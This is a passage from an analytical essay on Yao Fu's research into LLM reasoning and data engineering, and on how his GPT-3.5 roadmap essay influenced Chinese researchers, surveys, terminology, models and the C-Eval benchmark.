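Fu also cared about complex tasks because he expected language models to become something like an operating system, on which other people would build applications. Such a model would have to carry out complicated instructions while dealing with tools, users and the rest of its environment, and pleasant conversation is weak evidence that it can. In his thesis, Fu defines reasoning as what a model does on tasks that would make a person think slowly and deliberately. The definition includes common sense and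 strategy as well as mathematics.

The essay covers how to train, prompt and test models for this kind of work. At the Allen Institute, Fu and his colleagues had already obtained the best scores then known on the GSM8K word problems by prompting code-davinci-002 with examples that contained complex chains of thought.

To test reasoning, he and five collaborators released *Chain-of-Thought Hub* in May 2023, a collection of difficult benchmarks on which they compared the leading models. Larger models generally reasoned better. Only Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM 2 were comparable with GPT-4, and open models were behind. The largest LLaMA, with 65 billion weights, came close to code-davinci-002, which was the most encouraging result for open developers. Since OpenAI had made ChatGPT from that model or something like it, Fu and his collaborators thought that LLaMA could approach GPT-3.5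 with good further training, including RLHF. They advised open developers to work on better base models and on RLHF, because a small model that had only learned to imitate ChatGPT's conversation would not close the gap.

### Circuits for reasoning

Besides proposing separate circuits for memorising and for reasoning, Fu hypothesised in December 2024 that the structure of a reasoning circuit should match the computational graph of the problem it solves. In this graph, each quantity is a node, and edges connect it to whatever it depends on. He also estimated that a model can work through a graph of about 10 to 100 nodes and edges in one forward pass, the single run through its layers that produces one token.

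The omelette problem from his thesis has four given numbers (3 eggs, 7 days, 4 weeks and 12 to the dozen) and three results to calculate (21, 84 and 7). That makes seven nodes and six edges, two leading into each result, for a total of thirteen. By Fu's estimate, a good model could therefore solve it without writing out any steps. A problem with several hundred nodes would be too large for one pass, but the model could divide it into pieces and write out each intermediate result, which would explain why a chain of thought helps.

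Fu thought that a well-trained model using fewer than 10 billion weights per token should be able to handle most of the reasoning graphs in existing human knowledge. In 2022, he had believed that a chain of thought became worthwhile only in models several times that size. The figures are rough guesses. Researchers could check them by giving models problems with graphs of known size and requiring an immediate answer, although a model might answer correctly from memory.

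### What "better data" means

Every developer has to decide how much of each kind of data to use, and the argument over code is one instance of this problem. In his September 2023 essay on data engineering, Fu (2023) tried to state the problem precisely rather than offer a method for improving data.

For pretraining, Fu wanted the mixture of sources, data format and data order that would make a model learn fastest. He cared about how steeply the loss falls, while developers usually judge pretraining by the final loss. If one mixture reaches a given loss after 1 trillion tokens and another reaches it after 2 trillion, the first takes half the computing power.

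Loss is a flawed measure here because some kinds of text are easier to predict. Zhao and colleagues note that code is more regular than web pages and often gives a lower training loss, yet standalone programs did not make their models better at mathematics. Fu suggested measuring how quickly a model learns a particular skill, using the idea of grokking.

Grokking is a sudden change during training from memorising examples to applying a general rule. A small network learning a kind of arithmetic may soon give the right answer to every sum it has seen but still fail on new ones. After many more passes through the same examples, it starts getting the new ones right. Fu would measure how early in training this happens for each skill.

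It was unclear whether the idea applied to large models, which see most of their text only about once. Zhu, Fu and colleagues studied it in simplified language models in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024). To reproduce grokking reliably, they had to rescale the initial weights and adjust weight decay, a setting that pushes weights towards zero. They found that a model generalised only if its dataset exceeded a critical size.

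*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, a later study under more realistic conditions, found that grokking occurs in large-scale pretraining, but at different times for different groups of data. This supports Fu's choice to measure individual skills. It also means that no single number describes how fast a model learns, so a developer has to decide which skills matter most. Aryabumi's results require the same decision, because training data that was a quarter code was best for reasoning, while data with no code was best for facts.

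The order of training data also seems to matter. In *Data Science and Technology Towards AGI Part I*, Wang, Fu (Zixuan Fu, not Yao Fu) and colleagues (2026) sorted data into levels of quality. Models that received the better data in the later phases of training consistently beat models that received everything mixed together. Aryabumi and colleagues saw something similar in a short final phase with high-quality data. Reasoning improved by 3.6% when a fifth of that data was code, and did not improve when none of it was.

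For instruction tuning, Fu's goal was the smallest set of requests and responses that covers as much as possible of what users want. Taken literally, these aims conflict, because adding an unusual request improves coverage but makes the set larger. A developer has to fix one and optimise the other, for instance by looking for the best 10,000 examples. Other researchers were already taking this general approach. Wang and colleagues trace it to LIMA, a 2023 project whose principle was "less is more", and describe later methods that score examples for quality, coverage and complexity.

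Fu's most ambitious goal was a formula that would predict a model's results before training. From the pretraining data, the model's size, the tuning data and the training method, it would predict the loss, the score on each task and how much people would like the answers. Researchers have made progress on the part of this goal that concerns data mixtures. Zhao and colleagues describe two methods that use small models as stand-ins for a large one. DoReMi uses a single small model to work out how heavily to weight each data source. RegMix trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a regression to the results and uses it to estimate the best mixture for the large model.

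Both methods assume that what works in a small model will also work in a large one. Another difficulty, judging by Zhao's own results, is that the effects of different sources don't simply add up. Mathematical text raised scores in competitive programming by as much as 37.11% but lowered scores on other tests of reasoning about code by up to 17.30%, so a formula would have to include the interactions between sources as well as the contribution of each.

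Fu applied some of these ideas in the 2024 paper *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context*. He and his co-authors wanted a model trained on passages of about 4,000 tokens to use information anywhere in a passage of 128,000. They suspected that pretraining had already supplied most of this ability, and found that between 500 million and 5 billion tokens of further training were enough to bring it out. They got better results by favouring long documents within every source, while keeping the balance between sources unchanged, than by the usual method of adding more long documents, mainly books.

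## How much did his essays influence Chinese researchers and builders?

In the introduction to the Chinese roadmap essay, Fu and colleagues wrote that they hoped it would guide the open-source community in reproducing GPT-3.5. Evidence of whether it did so in China varies widely in strength. A repost shows that one person thought the essay worth copying, while a citation shows that an author knew of it, though not that it changed the author's mind. When lecturers and report writers use the essay, its ideas reach people who may never open the original. It is hardest to show that developers built something differently because of it, since they rarely explain their choices and might have made the same ones anyway.

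### Copies and readers

On cnblogs, a Chinese blogging site for programmers, one user reposted the essay by Fu and colleagues in a series on Python and deep learning. The copy gives the credit Fu asked for, keeping the names, the acknowledgements and his request itself at the top. Another reader kept the essay in a set of study notes on GitBook, a site for publishing documentation. Above the text, this reader added links to the original and to an article on in-context learning, and labelled the whole "original text (plus some notes)". This reader probably read the essay, since they annotated it, but a copy without notes doesn't show that the person who posted it did.

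Two accounts aimed at software engineers, Architecture Digest and Top Architect, also ran versions of the essay. These survive on the aggregator BestHub as *Analyzing the Emergent Abilities of ChatGPT and the Technical Roadmap of GPT‑3.5* and *A Technical Roadmap of GPT‑3.5*, respectively. Both open much as Fu does, with the surprise ChatGPT caused and the question of where its abilities came from. Each has the account's name at the top, where Fu wanted his own, and neither English summary mentions him. The accounts may have credited him in their Chinese posts, since the summaries could be BestHub's work. Still, these versions are the best sign that the essay reached people other than specialists in language processing.

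Fu may know more about his readership than he has made public, because the English page he wrote with colleagues contains a tracker from Notionlytics, which counts visits to Notion pages. The Chinese page lists other versions, including a PDF and the English original, but nothing on Zhihu or on WeChat, the messaging app where many Chinese accounts publish articles. It also invites readers to discuss the essay with the author on Twitter, which China blocks. The GitBook reader linked to Notion too, so at least some copies seem to have come from there. Without figures from Zhihu or WeChat, nobody can say whether a popular post there reached far more people than all of these copies.

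### Slides and reports from early 2023

The clearest credited use of Fu's work in teaching material is a February 2023 slide deck by Xu Xingcheng, *ChatGPT算法与模型能力理解* ("Understanding ChatGPT's algorithms and model abilities"). Five slides cite Fu as their source. They cover the route from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, the stages of training, a comparison of models, a diagram headed "Understanding", and a method for making a small model good at one task. The method comes from Fu's research, so Xu had followed his papers as well as his essays. In this method, code-davinci-002 writes 40 new chain-of-thought solutions to training questions, and the researchers train a model of up to 11 billion parameters on those that reach the right answer.

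Near the end, Xu lists what a person should understand about ChatGPT: the importance of text and code in the training data, what each training step contributes, scaling laws, emergent abilities, and what the model believes and how to change it. These are nearly the same topics the roadmap essay covers, but Xu credits nobody on the slide. The missing credit means little, because Xu explains at the start that most of the material comes from the internet, papers and reports, and apologises for any missing credits.

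The Harbin report of March 2023 is harder to interpret. Che and colleagues do not name Fu in their text or their 100 references, but they repeat several points that were distinctive in his account. They describe two lines of development after GPT-3, one for code and one for instructions, which later merged. They also say ChatGPT descends from code-davinci-002. They list four things human feedback taught it: to answer in detail, to answer fairly, to refuse improper questions and to refuse questions beyond its knowledge. The Chinese roadmap essay lists the same four in the same order and in nearly the same words.

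Che and colleagues also write that OpenAI continued training ChatGPT's base model on 159 GB of code, that step-by-step reasoning emerged as a result, and that this broke the scaling law. They could have taken the figure from OpenAI's Codex paper, since they list it beside Codex in a table, but OpenAI had not linked the figure to code-davinci-002. Fu had, and he too had written of transcending scaling laws. When two writers share an unsupported step, rather than a fact both could have found in the same source, it is more likely that one has read the other or that both have read some third writer. Somebody at Harbin probably knew the essay, directly or through a copy.

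If so, Fu's caution did not carry over. He had called the link between code and reasoning a hypothesis, but Che and colleagues state it as fact in their first chapter. In their last chapter, they write that the reason for ChatGPT's reasoning ability is still a mystery. Different teams drafted the two chapters, which may explain the contradiction.

### How the surveys treated him

Academic surveys better show which ideas lasted, because their writers had more time to check. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), by researchers at Renmin University of China, cites the roadmap essay for the speculation that chain-of-thought ability may come from training on code. It presents the idea as a conjecture, much as Fu would have wanted. The citation of a personal web page also suggests that the idea had no better published source at the time.

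The Fudan researchers Shu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models*, mention the same idea only as "one view", without naming or citing a source, and then argue against it. Their first counterexample is BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, which was pretrained on a great deal of GitHub code but did not show chain-of-thought reasoning. They also cite UnifiedQA and Microsoft's KOSMOS, which reasoned fairly well without much training on code. BLOOM is evidence that code is not enough, and the other two models are evidence that it may not be necessary, but code could still help.

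Writers may leave out Fu's name through neglect, or because an idea has become so familiar that nobody thinks of it as one person's. Many people had repeated the claim about code by the time Shu and colleagues revised their survey in September 2023. Six months earlier, Che and colleagues had already called the use of code in pretraining a growing consensus, and they credited part of the evidence to Stanford's HELM comparison, which Fu had also used.

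The strongest response to the essay is still the experiment by Ma, Yu and colleagues on a question Fu had raised. Whatever its result, the experiment shows that the essay influenced research.

### Other routes to the same ideas

Much of what Chinese writers had in common with Fu was available elsewhere. OpenAI's paper on instruction-following explains how to combine supervised tuning with human feedback, and Google researchers had described chains of thought and emergent abilities before Fu did. Che and colleagues cite OpenAI's blog for the two lines of development and OpenAI's papers for most of the training method. A good Chinese explanation of RLHF is therefore not evidence that its author had read Fu. Fu's own contribution was to propose which model came from which and which training step supplied which ability, so those proposals are where to look for his influence.

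Fu had a rival in Zhang Junlin, who led research on new technology at the social media company Weibo. In January 2023, Zhang published a very long essay on Zhihu, *通向AGI之路* ("The road to AGI"). Zhang reviewed how large models store knowledge, what changes as they grow, how in-context learning works and how to improve reasoning, including by pretraining on code. The essay appeared a few weeks after Fu's Chinese texts, so anyone writing in February or March could have drawn on both.

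Xu's slides suggest that at least one person did. An uncredited slide places knowledge of word forms and syntax in the network's lower and middle layers and knowledge of meaning in its middle and upper layers. It also describes factual knowledge as an implicit knowledge graph held in the model's weights. The wording closely follows Zhang's. Fu's roadmap essay is about which parts of training produced the models' abilities and doesn't cover which layers hold which knowledge. The deck takes its account of how OpenAI trained the models from Fu, but its account of their inner workings seems to come from Zhang.

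Some of the essay's influence in China may owe nothing to the Chinese translation. The English text by Fu and colleagues came out a week earlier, and Fu was still editing it in May 2023. Chinese researchers in this field routinely read and publish in English. The Renmin researchers cite the essay under its English title, as does *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability*, which highlights the trade-off between in-context learning and instruction tuning, and the question of whether tuning unlocks abilities or injects them. The Chinese version probably mattered most to students and working engineers, who would have found thousands of words of technical English difficult and who are also the readers least likely to cite the essay.

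### The test of vocabulary

The bilingual glossary in Fu's Chinese edition provides a small check on the translation's influence. In late 2022, several English terms had no settled Chinese equivalent. If many people learned these terms from Fu, his translations of them should appear in later documents.

| English term | Fu and colleagues | Xu Xingcheng | Che and colleagues | Shu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
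| Emergent ability | 突现能力 | 涌现能力 | 涌现能力 | 涌现能力 |
| Scaling law | 缩放法则 | 尺度法则 | left in English | 规模定律 |
| In-context learning | 上下文学习 | 上下文学习 | 语境学习 | 情景学习 |
| Chain of thought | 思维链 | 思维链 | 思维链 | 思维链 |

Fu translated "emergence" as 突现 (appearing suddenly), but the standard term for language models became 涌现 (welling up), which Chinese writers on complex systems already used. Of the three Chinese documents, two translate "scaling laws" in different ways and one leaves it untranslated, and none matches his version. All three documents share his term for "chain of thought", 思维链, but it is a literal translation that any translator might have chosen.

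The result counts against the idea that the Chinese edition taught people how to talk about these models, but it is less informative about whether they took up his arguments. Xu credited him on five slides and still wrote 涌现, and the Harbin report uses his four-part list alongside the rival term. One would expect both from readers who used the English version, or who read the Chinese one and corrected its vocabulary.

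### What people built

Fudan University's chatbot MOSS shows how hard it is to trace an idea's influence on a product. Che and colleagues describe it as the first conversational large language model in China, released on 20 February 2023, two months after the Chinese roadmap essay. Its developers started from CodeGen, a model of 16 billion weights that the American company Salesforce had trained largely on code. That choice is consistent with belief in Fu's hypothesis, but few open models of that size were available, and CodeGen may simply have been the best of them. Two of the developers, Sun Tianxiang and Qiu Xipeng, were among the Fudan researchers who later doubted that training on code explains models' reasoning ability.

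The best-documented link between Fu and a Chinese developer is through one of his papers, not an essay. 01.AI extended its models to read 200,000 tokens at once, as described in its technical report *Yi* (2024). The company shared the assumption in Fu's 128K-context paper that pretraining had already supplied most of the ability. It trained on 5 billion more tokens and wrote that its choice of data mostly followed his paper and one other.

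This is a clear acknowledgement, but 01.AI also called Fu's work concurrent. It had released its first models with the longer limit in November 2023, three months before his paper appeared. Since the company's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, had supported Fu's research on long texts, ideas may well have passed in both directions. The case shows that Fu was in close contact with a leading Chinese developer, but it is not evidence that the company learned from his blog.

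### C-Eval

Fu probably influenced Chinese models most visibly through *C-Eval* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a test of 13,948 multiple-choice questions in Chinese. The questions cover 52 subjects at four levels, from middle school to professional examinations. Fu was one of the paper's thirteen authors. Another was He Junxian of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, whom Fu and colleagues had thanked for comments on a draft of the roadmap essay.

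The team designed C-Eval to limit cheating, deliberate or not, since a model that has seen an exam during pretraining can answer from memory. It avoided well-known national exams where it could and preferred mock and local ones, often from PDF or Word files that web crawlers are less likely to pick up as clean text. It also kept the answers to the main test set private, so developers had to submit their models' answers to get a score. Eight of the hardest subjects, including advanced mathematics and college physics, make up a separate set called C-Eval Hard. This set fits Fu's argument, published the same month, that difficult tasks distinguish strong models from weak ones.

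In the first results, GPT-4 averaged 68.7% and was the only model above 60%. Chinese developers took up the test quickly. The Baichuan 2, InternLM, DeepSeek LLM and Yi teams all reported scores on it, which gave them a common measure in their own language. By late June 2023, about six weeks after the release, ChatGLM2, from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu, led the public ranking with 71.1, ahead of GPT-4, though few people who used both would have called ChatGLM2 the better model.

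An experiment in *DeepSeek LLM* (2024) shows how such a gap can arise. DeepSeek's researchers added 20 million Chinese multiple-choice questions to the training of their chat model with 7 billion weights. Its C-Eval score rose from 47.0 to 71.3, higher than GPT-4's original result. Its score on TriviaQA, where a model has to produce the answer instead of choosing from a list, stayed at 57.9. The model had become much better at multiple-choice exams without any sign that it knew more. Keeping the test answers secret does not prevent this, because a developer can train on millions of similar questions without seeing the real ones. DeepSeek left the extra questions out of the training of its released models, reasoning that they would only fit the models to the benchmarks.
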